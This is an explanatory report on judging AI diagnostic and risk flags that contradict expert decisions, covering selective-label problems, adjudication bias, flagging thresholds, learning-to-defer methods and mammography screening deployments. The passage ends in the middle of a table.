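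A heart attack after a visit does not prove that a test would have prevented harm. The best evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment instead. The nurses who first assess patients can influence what a doctor does later, for instance by mentioning that someone with chest pain is sweating. Doctors therefore test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive.

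The researchers compared 3,951 shifts, allowing for the hour, the day of the week and the time of year. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease. Across all patients, more testing had no detectable effect on health over the following year. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third.

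The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The standard error is nearly half as large as the key estimate. In one of the paper's comparisons, high-testing shifts tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients and low-testing shifts tested 5.8%. A fall of 2.5 points in mortality would then mean one life saved for every ten or so extra tests. In another comparison, for Monday evenings, the rates were 19.9% and 16.8%, so the same fall would require most of the extra tests to save a life. The comparisons group the shifts differently, but both imply a benefit that looks too large for a treatment that the researchers elsewhere assume removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage.

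Staff on high-testing shifts may also have given better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that low-risk patients would then have benefited too, but they did not. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since good care may matter most to the sickest patients. The experiment also cannot show whether testing would help people whom no shift would have tested.

The estimated number of missing tests is correspondingly uncertain, ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors ordered. Even on the lowest estimate, under the best policy doctors would order 47% fewer tests overall, but 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients they currently leave untested. A second analysis, of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, also found both over-testing and under-testing. Those records had no ECG or troponin results, so the researchers could not check for frailty in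 the same way.

The study also suggests which patients doctors overlook. At the same predicted risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who complained of chest pain. The version of the model that best predicted doctors' choices used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted blockages used 224. A flag from the model may therefore be most useful for patients who don't have chest pain and whose risk comes from many small signs in their records.

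### Bail decisions

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial create the same gap in the evidence. If a judge releases someone, researchers can see whether that person commits another crime, but if the judge jails them, nobody can know what they would have done. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

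Suppose two judges see similar defendants, but a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, all of whose outcomes are known. Researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the lenient judge's remaining 80 commit fewer crimes, the algorithm has picked out risky defendants better than the strict judge did.

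In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may have aims besides reducing overall crime, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. But the simulated policies reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

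These figures describe what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions, not whether judges should always accept its advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, again allowing for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, so these judges rarely made good use of any extra information they had about the defendants.

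### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can settle a disagreement between a model and an expert by waiting, if the disease eventually shows itself whatever the expert decided. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Norwegian researchers studied mammograms that AI had scored in the top 5% for risk but two radiologists had cleared. They counted a woman as free of cancer only if her next two screening rounds were also negative, a follow-up of up to six years. With a shorter wait, they could have mistaken an early warning of a slow-growing cancer for a false alarm.

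When long follow-up determines whether a flag was correct, as in the Dutch screening study, a flag can count as correct even though nobody had a reason to act on it at the time. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* looked back at 61 women whose cancers were found by screening and whose two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10%. On mammograms from four years before diagnosis, two models marked the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of cases. But when two radiologists re-examined the images, already knowing about the cancers, they classified 89% as showing no sign of cancer or only a faint, non-specific one. Follow-up supports many of these flags, but a second look in the clinic would probably have dismissed them. Because the study included only women who developed cancer, it cannot show how often the models make similar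 marks in women who do not.

Whether the model marked the right place also matters. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. The software gave 10 of the women a raised score, but marked the cancer in only three of them. An audit that checked only whether each woman developed cancer would credit the software with all 10, but in the other seven cases a radiologist who followed the mark would have looked at the wrong part of the breast.

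### Using a better test

A more accurate test can give an answer without the wait. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran software on 23,251 chest X-rays from a hospital in Taiwan without showing doctors the results. Only 24% of the software's positive results matched the radiologists' reports. But rib fractures are easy to miss on an X-ray, so the reports could be wrong. The researchers selected 11 patients whose reports did not mention a fracture the software had flagged, and who had also had a CT scan, which shows bone in much more detail. The scans confirmed a fracture in seven. In the other four, the software had mistaken things such as a bra clasp or the edge of a shoulder blade for a fracture.

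Applying that rate to all 1,357 apparent false alarms would be a mistake. That would imply over 860 missed fractures, more than the 589 cases that the radiologists found. Huang and colleagues chose the 11 cases as illustrations, and doctors probably order CT scans for patients with more serious injuries. This is another example of the selective labels problem, because results from the better test are available only for patients whom a doctor thought worth scanning.

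Checking only the disagreements also distorts the comparison. A CT scan can show that one of the software's apparent false alarms was correct, but nobody scans the patients whom both the software and the radiologist called positive, some of whom might have no fracture. Nobody looks for fractures that both missed either, and the Stockholm study of brain haemorrhages had the same gap. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference standard, says that researchers generally advise against checking only disagreements because it gives biased estimates. Also testing a random sample of the cases where the two agree would reduce the bias.

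### Asking the patient

When a condition matters mainly because of how it feels, the patient's own account can serve as the standard. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than others, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss physical damage.

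Researchers trained a model on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the radiologist's grade. On X-rays from 1,295 other patients, the standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and other patients, while the model's scores accounted for 43%. The model must have used something relevant in the images that the grades left out. If the researchers had scored the model against the grades, they would have counted each of these discoveries as an error.

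Patients' reports also have limits. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. Predicting pain better does not show that surgery would relieve it.

### Asking another expert

When none of this evidence is available, researchers usually ask another expert to decide who was right. This is quick and needs no further tests, but the second expert may have the same training and blind spots as the first, and may be reluctant to overrule a colleague.

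A study of lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers, shows how hard the result can be to interpret. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared commercial software's findings with the radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed in some way on 546 scans (84%). Digumarthy, a chest radiologist with 21 years of experience, reviewed these scans and agreed with the original report on all but two. The researchers conclude that the software performed poorly.

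Some of the software's mistakes seem clear. In one example it placed a nodule in the wrong part of the lung, which another radiologist can easily check. On 206 of the 546 scans, the differences concerned only details that would not affect the patient's care. The other 340 had more serious differences, but many of these did not point to a possible miss by the radiologist. Of the 340, 160 involved the size, type or location of a nodule. The other 180 involved detection, but these include nodules that the radiologist reported and the software missed, and the paper does not say how many. The line between serious and minor differences is also uncertain. The study generally counts a solid nodule as serious from 6 mm, yet two of its examples of serious misses by the software are nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

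The design also left some correct flags out of the count. The radiologists could see the software's output when they wrote their reports. If it flagged a nodule they had overlooked, they could add it, and the scan would count as an agreement. In the remaining disagreements, a radiologist had already had the chance to consider the software's finding and reject it. The study therefore cannot show how many nodules the software would have caught if the radiologists had read the scans without it.

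There are also reasons to doubt the adjudication. Digumarthy saw the original report and the software's output, worked at the same institution as the radiologists, and had no biopsies or later scans to check the answer against. Evidence from breast screening suggests that seeing a colleague's verdict affects a reader's own judgment. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a comparison in which a screening programme caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and 75.5% when the second reader did. False alarms were slightly more common when the second reader did not know, at 2.6% of women rather than 2.2%.

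Experts who read images independently also disagree more often than this. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, two readers who saw neither the software's output nor any earlier report disagreed on 4.74% of X-rays. Digumarthy disagreed with the original report on only two of the 546 disputed scans (0.4%), even though these should include more difficult cases than usual. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of image and asked different questions, but it is hard to believe that an independent reader would have corrected so few reports.

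The review's result was probably near-unanimous both because many of the software's outputs were poor and because the review was unlikely to reveal the good ones. We cannot tell from the result how much each contributed. A fairer test would hide which reading came from the software, then follow the disputed nodules to see which ones grew. Hiding the source would prevent reviewers from deferring to a colleague, but only the follow-up could reveal a nodule that radiologists tend to misjudge in the same way. Arbitrators in NHS breast screening can reject a correct flag for similar reasons, and a later cancer may expose the mistake.

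### Flags that drop out of the analysis

An adjudicator can also decide which flags count. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied 265 patients whose scans had led to a report of cancer in the spine. All had an earlier scan on which the radiologist had reported no such cancer. The researchers ran their employer's AI software on the earlier scans. It flagged 200 of them, and a single radiologist reviewed the flags.

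The analysis left out 163 of the 200 cases. In 85, the software had marked a different place from where the cancer was later found. In 43, the later finding turned out to be unclear, harmless, widespread or unchanged, so it could not be used to test early detection. Another 25 were false alarms caused by benign changes such as wear in the spine. Five cases had technical problems, and in five others the researchers thought an earlier miss was implausible. That left 37 patients in whom the software had apparently marked the cancer before anyone reported it. The radiologist could see 25 of these cancers without help and recognized the other 12 only after seeing the software's marks.

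The exclusions make sense for testing whether software can ever find these cancers early, but less sense for judging how useful its flags would be. A radiologist would have had to check most of the 163 as well, because nobody could have known at the time of the earlier scan that a marked spot would later prove harmless. Of all 200 flags, 37 (18.5%) pointed to the later cancer. Some of the 85 marks in other places may have been real findings, but the study was not designed to establish that.

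The adjudication may also have favoured the software. The radiologist saw its marks and the later report before deciding whether each mark was correct, which could make a faint shadow look more convincing. Most patients had no biopsy result, and 15 of the 37 had no follow-up after the scan on which a radiologist first reported the cancer. The researchers had chosen all 265 patients because a later report described cancer in the spine. Few patients in ordinary practice have such cancers, so a hospital using the software should expect an even smaller share of the software's flags to be right.

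## Choosing which cases to flag

In the spinal study, 37 of the software's 200 flags pointed to a cancer that doctors reported later. Whether that is a good rate depends on how much it helps to catch a cancer early, how much work each flag creates, and what a reviewer does with the flag. The same factors determine whether a system should flag a case that an expert has called normal.

### The flagging rule

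Suppose a radiologist has cleared a woman's mammogram. Let p be the chance that she has cancer, given both the model's score and the radiologist's negative reading. A second look always costs some of a reader's time, R. If she has cancer, the second look changes the decision with probability a and brings a benefit B. If she is healthy, it changes the decision with probability b, and she goes through a needless recall at a cost F. The flag is worth raising when the expected benefit exceeds the expected costs:

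p·a·B > (1 − p)·b·F + R

Solving for p gives the lowest probability that justifies a flag:

p > (b·F + R) / (a·B + b·F)

As an invented example, suppose one review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a false recall as 20 and a missed cancer as 500. If a second look changes the decision for 60% of women with cancer and 5% of healthy women, a case is worth flagging only when p is above 2/301, or about 0.7%. If reviewers act on only 40% of the cancers, the minimum rises to 1.0%. If they act on none, no case is worth flagging, however likely cancer is.

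### Why the score overstates the probability

The value of p is usually lower than the model's score alone suggests, because an expert has already looked and found nothing. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 women with the same fairly high score have cancer. A radiologist who catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women will clear 20 women with cancer and 810 without it. The chance of cancer among the 830 cleared women is therefore 2.4%, compared with 10% among all 1,000.

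Even the 2.4% estimate may be too high. Cancers with high scores tend to be easy to see, so the radiologist may catch more than 80% of them. If the radiologist catches 95%, only 5 of the 815 cleared women would have cancer. That is 0.6%, just below the 0.7% needed to justify a flag in the example above. The more the expert's errors overlap with the model's, the faster p falls.

The most direct way to estimate p is to take past cases that experts cleared, group them by score, and count how many in each group turned out to have the disease. This requires long follow-up, for the reasons given in the previous section. Using the score itself as p is risky, even leaving aside the expert's judgment, because many scores are not probabilities. For example, Google's mammography system ranks women well by risk, but its scores do not exactly match their chances of having cancer.

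### A strict threshold and a loose one

Suppose experts have cleared 10,000 cases, and 20 of them are missed cancers. A hospital is choosing between two thresholds:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed cancers among them | 8 | 12 |
| Share of those cancers that reviewers accept | 60% | 40% |
| Cancers found | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The loose threshold catches more cancers in theory but no more in practice, and it takes ten times the work. If reviewers wrongly recall 5% of the healthy women whose cases they review, the loose threshold also leads to about 49 false recalls, compared with about 5 for the strict one.

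Reviewers may well accept fewer flags at the loose threshold, where they would see about 82 false flags for every true one, compared with about 12 at the strict threshold. So a and b can change with the threshold, and a hospital cannot choose a threshold well without measuring how its reviewers respond.

The average cancer rate among flagged cases can also mislead. Of the 1,000 cases flagged at the loose threshold, 1.2% are cancers, above the 1.0% minimum calculated for reviewers who accept 40% of the cancers. But lowering the threshold adds 900 cases with only 4 cancers among them, or 0.4%. These added cases are not worth reviewing, even if reviewers still accept 60%.

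### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have mostly studied a related problem called deferral, in which a system assigns each case to either the model or the expert. Older methods let a model decline to answer when it was unsure, with the same penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with the expert's own expected error on the case. If s is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it does not, the loss on each case is

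(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss)

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. The older methods would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them itself, despite its uncertainty. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

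Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system in one step. The ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Training a neural network to minimize the number of errors directly is impractical, because a small adjustment to the network usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no way to tell which adjustments would reduce it. Researchers therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimizing it leads to the same decisions.

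In their method, the network has one output for each possible diagnosis and another for "defer". It converts these into shares, written q, that add up to 1. If the true answer is y and the expert's answer is m, the loss on a case is

−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes the network towards the correct diagnosis, and the second pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right.

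Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of having cancer, and the expert is right about such patients 80% of the time. The best possible shares are these three numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 39% for healthy, 17% for cancer and 44% for deferring, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the model would decide.

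A simpler method is to train the model on its own, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defer to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. But the first model then uses part of its limited capacity on cases the expert already handles well. With only 2,000 training images of everyday objects and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler one 62.3%. With the full training set, their method's average advantage was about one percentage point. In another test, they simulated an expert from labels that people had given to images. The expert alone was right about 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the simpler method and 96.3% for theirs.

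The proof that this loss leads to the ideal rule assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that without this flexibility, minimizing the loss might not find a model that avoids every error by working with the expert, even if one exists among the permitted models.

Flagging happens after the expert has answered, so a flagging system can use that answer, while a deferral system has to predict whether the expert will be right. Flagging also adds work, whereas deferral can save the expert time. Both depend on knowing where the expert tends to go wrong, and researchers have adapted deferral to screening in ways that closely resemble flagging.

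### Two thresholds in breast screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a system with a lower and an upper threshold. The system marks mammograms below the lower threshold as normal. If a mammogram is above the upper threshold and the radiologist gives it a low suspicion score on first reading, the system then shows a warning, which they call a safety net. The radiologist reads everything else without seeing the model's result.

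They simulated this on mammograms from two German screening sites whose data were not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The model alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. But with both thresholds, the model and radiologists together reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and the model correctly marked 63% of examinations as normal. The model did better than the radiologists on cases where its score was very high or very low.

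The study also shows what happens as the upper threshold falls. In the table, the lower threshold stays the same. The first column gives the model's specificity at the upper threshold, and the last column compares each row with the one above it, assuming that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer.

| Upper threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.4% | 95.0% | – |
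| 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | about 80 |
| 97% | 90.6% | 93.7% | about 120 |
| 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | about 180 |

Each step finds more cancers, but adds more false alarms per additional cancer than the last. These false alarms would go to a consensus meeting of radiologists, so not all of them would become recalls.

The simulation assumes that the radiologist accepts every warning, right or wrong, which means setting both a and b to 1 in the flagging rule. The data include only cancers that screening found, so another reader had also caught each cancer that the safety net caught. The study therefore cannot show how many cancers the safety net would catch that both readers missed. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the system and funded the study.

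### Adding deferral to a finished model

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the models they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome for each past case. It uses these to learn the ranges of scores in which to rely on the clinician.

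If the model's score is above its threshold for cancer, deferring to the clinician changes the result only when the clinician would clear the woman. Deferring then avoids a false alarm if she is healthy and causes a miss if she has cancer. CoDoC therefore compares how common these two situations are at each score, using weights the hospital chooses. This is equivalent to the flagging rule with no review costs and every flag accepted, so the model's answer is used when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·F.

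Past data may contain few cancers at any given score, so many pairs of thresholds can perform equally well on those data but differently on new patients. CoDoC addresses this by smoothing, which means that each past case also counts towards nearby scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference with large data sets, but that CoDoC did better than a direct search for thresholds on a US data set with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

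They tested CoDoC on 25,856 women from two English screening centres. When it deferred to the usual double reading, it found as many cancers as double reading alone while recalling 41 women per 1,000 rather than 48. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Like the German study, this was a simulation based on past decisions, so it does not show how readers would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

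Combining a model with an expert does not always help. With five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC improved on three but not on the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave it an unfair advantage by allowing up to ten separate score ranges and tuning it on the test cases, but it still barely improved on those two systems. A hospital could run the same check before buying a flagging system, since a model that cannot improve on the clinicians' decisions with this advantage is unlikely to do so in practice.

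Besides a score near the middle, a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can indicate that it may be wrong. A Dutch proposal described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) uses this estimate to send uncertain examinations to two radiologists, while the model alone decides the others. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that in a retrospective test on more than 41,000 mammograms, this cut radiologists' workload by 38% with similar recall and detection rates.

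### Automating a case or showing the prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) used an online fact-checking experiment to compare policies for deciding which cases to automate and when to show people the AI's prediction. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction.

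Agarwal and colleagues report that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the predictions added very little.

The result suggests a limit on what flags can achieve, although fact-checking online is very different from reading mammograms. In screening, the best policy from the experiment would mean recalling patients with very high scores without anyone's approval. NHS rules require two human readers, so a flag there can only prompt another review, and the benefit depends on how the reviewer responds. The drop in effort is also a reason to show the model's result only after the expert has reached a decision.

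Their method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI's prediction, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. This may not hold in radiology. Two women could have the same score, one because of a faint shadow the radiologist has already considered and the other because of an obvious lump the radiologist never looked at. The second woman's case is a much better one to flag. *A Bayesian Framework* therefore gives a central role to how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's.

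### Finding what a radiologist left out

A single score for the whole image helps little when a radiologist reports one abnormality and misses another. The patient already counts as abnormal, so the radiologist and the model appear to agree. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) built a system called RADAR that compares the places the radiologist and the model have marked on a chest X-ray.

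RADAR works in three steps:

1. A detection model draws boxes around areas that look abnormal. Where boxes overlap, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence.
2. For each remaining box, the system calculates its overlap with each of the radiologist's boxes, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
3. If a box has no overlap with any of the radiologist's, the system flags it as a possible omission.

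The model detects abnormalities but does not name them. Radiologists often agree that something is wrong but disagree about what to call it, and the detector was more accurate when Vutukuri and colleagues trained it with a single category for all abnormalities.

They had no collection of real omissions to test RADAR on, so they simulated omissions by deleting a radiologist's mark from about 30% of abnormal X-rays. RADAR found 204 of the 263 deleted findings (78%), and 44% of its flags were correct, which implies about 260 false ones. They also tried a version that first screened out X-rays that looked normal. I estimate from the published percentages that this would have avoided about 60 false flags but lost about 22 correct ones.

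RADAR would probably do worse in practice. The researchers chose which marks to delete at random, but radiologists are more likely to miss findings that are hard to see. Half of the test X-rays were abnormal, and a lower share in ordinary work would mean more false flags for each correct one. The overlap rule also prevents RADAR from flagging some missed findings, such as a small nodule inside a large box that the radiologist drew around an enlarged heart.

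The method also needs radiologists to mark their findings on the image. Readers in NHS breast screening do not routinely do this digitally, so a similar system there would need them to change how they work or need a way to extract the locations from their notes.

### Experts who differ or change

The right threshold also depends on who read the case. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 women with the same score have cancer. Suppose two radiologists each clear 90% of the healthy women, but the first catches 70% of the cancers and the second catches 95%. Then 3.6% of the women the first radiologist clears will have cancer, compared with 0.6% of those the second clears. If the minimum cancer rate for flagging is 0.7%, the system should flag the first radiologist's cleared cases but not the second's.

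Early deferral methods assumed a single expert. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, researchers first extended the most common surrogate losses to several experts in 2023, but those versions had the same weakness described earlier. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) considers alternatives to the usual approach of adding outputs for deferral. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning while the experts vary.

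Setting a separate threshold for each reader takes more data than most hospitals have. In the Chinese pregnancy study, a typical doctor had too few abnormal births for researchers to distinguish skill from luck. A rule based on the average reader may still be useful. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with readers whose decisions were not in its training data, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them.

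Differences in specialist skill may be easier to measure when they are large and consistent. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognizing early liver scarring. A system that used this difference reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 74–92%.

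### When a threshold drifts

A threshold that works at first can become wrong as machines, patients and readers change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows that this can quickly become a problem, even with an accurate model. Google's researchers and their NHS colleagues first ran the company's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, while the first reader caught 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

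The system also gave a positive result for 25% of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases, but the exact spot in only 58%. In a simulation where the system replaced the second reader, it and the first reader together caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two had caught. The number of arbitration readings rose by 60%.

The researchers then ran the system at two London services with 12 screening sites, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016, and the new mammograms dated from late 2023 and early 2024. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

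The model still ranked women well by risk. In both the old and the new data, a breast with cancer scored higher than a healthy one about 98% of the time, counting only cancers found at that screen. But the scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer corresponded to the same risk. In the earlier example, if a shift like this doubled the strict threshold's flags from 100 to 200 without catching any more cancers, the share of correct flags would fall from 8% to 4%.

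One cause was equipment. In the earlier data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one by the same manufacturer. The mix of patients also differed, and the human readers had become more specific since 2016. A change in the readers affects a flagging system even if the model's scores stay the same. If readers recall fewer doubtful cases, they may clear more women who have cancer, which would raise p.

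The researchers aimed to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After they raised the threshold, the system recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both. The system met the target at the first service but was still more than five points above the readers' rate at the second.

The researchers used recall rates because the true outcomes would take years to appear, and the trial run included only 73 cancers found by screening. A change in the rate gives an early warning, but it cannot show whether the scores have shifted or more women have cancer. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the change than in the weeks before. A service that always adjusted its threshold to keep the rate constant could miss a real increase in disease. The researchers expect that adjusting the threshold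 can correct moderate shifts, but that major changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the model.

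## Who takes the second look, and when

Once the threshold is set, someone has to check the cases the software flags. The software can prompt the radiologist who has just cleared a case, or pass the case to a colleague. The check can happen before the patient gets the result, or after the report has gone out. Hospitals have tried several of these arrangements on real patients, mostly in breast screening, and their results show roughly how many second looks it takes to find one more cancer.

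### Prompting the same reader

Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation of Vara's safety net that radiologists would accept every warning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how German radiologists responded to real warnings. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

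Germany also uses double reading. If either radiologist finds an examination suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. During PRAIM, each radiologist could choose between Vara's software and the usual software for every examination. Vara's software put no marks on the images during the first reading. If the radiologist cleared an examination that the software had given a very high score, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

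At least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software for 260,739 women. The table follows the safety net through these examinations.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The score passed the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| A radiologist cleared the examination and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman had a recall | 541 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

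In the 1,726 cases where the score passed the threshold but no alert appeared, the radiologist using the software had already called the examination suspicious. Radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, and the alerts led to the detection of about one cancer for every 11 shown. CAD produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer detected. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those the software had not classified.

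The study's design does not support Eisemann and colleagues' claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. An alert depends only on the decision of the radiologist using the software. The other radiologist reads the same images independently, and one suspicious reading is enough to send the case to the conference. For 152,970 of the women, only one of the two used the software, and the other could not see its results. If the radiologist using the software cleared a woman with cancer and then accepted the alert, the other may already have spotted the tumour unaided. The rate of additional cancers found is therefore at most one per 11 alerts.

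The comparison with ordinary double reading is a better guide to the benefit. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The difference is about 1.0 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so nearly all of them could be additional, or fewer than half.

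The recall rate hardly changed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. With the software, 17.9% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 14.9% without it, and 64.5% of biopsies found cancer, compared with 59.2%.

More than half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. With the software, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Some cases of DCIS would never spread, and treating them harms women without any benefit, but others would have become invasive before the next screen. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more about the balance of harm and benefit after two to three years of follow-up, when they can count interval cancers.

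Radiologists found fewer high-grade invasive cancers with the software (0.6 per 1,000) than without it (0.8). This drop is hard to explain by the alerts, which can only add cancers to the count. It may be due to chance, a remaining difference between the groups, or the "normal" tag that the software also puts on low-scoring examinations.

### When radiologists choose which cases to read with AI

The groups differed because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their list of cases before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's software initially could not enlarge all four images at once, and because a conference ran more smoothly when both readers had marked the images in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the tag, compared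 with 53.3% in the control group, and the control group contained more women with cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the chance that its two readers would use the software, given who they were and whether the examination had the tag. They gave the most weight to examinations where this chance was close to 50%. Before this adjustment, the software group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 against 6.0, an increase of about 8%, which the adjustment raised to 17.6%. The software group's recall rate was higher before the adjustment, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but lower after it.

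Adjusting the data in several other ways gave similar results. The researchers also ran the analysis on a sham intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval around that figure runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias of several percentage points. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara.

### An extra arbitrator after two readers

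The safety net responds to one radiologist's decision, so some of its alerts concern cancers that the other radiologist will catch. A service can avoid this by waiting until both have finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an early live test at four sites of MaMMa Klinika, a screening provider in Hungary. Two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. If she was not going to be recalled but an AI system called Mia flagged her case, an additional arbitrator examined the images with Mia's marks on them and could recall her.

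The clinic started at one site, where a senior radiologist reviewed 396 flagged cases and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. It then extended the pilot to all four sites, where three additional arbitrators read every flagged case and one of them made the final decision after considering all their opinions. When the system went into routine use in July 2022, the clinic chose a stricter threshold to limit the work, and a single arbitrator decided each case. Ng and colleagues also simulated an even stricter threshold on the same data.

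| | Extended pilot | Routine use | Routine use, even stricter threshold (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 9,112 | 15,953 | 15,953 |
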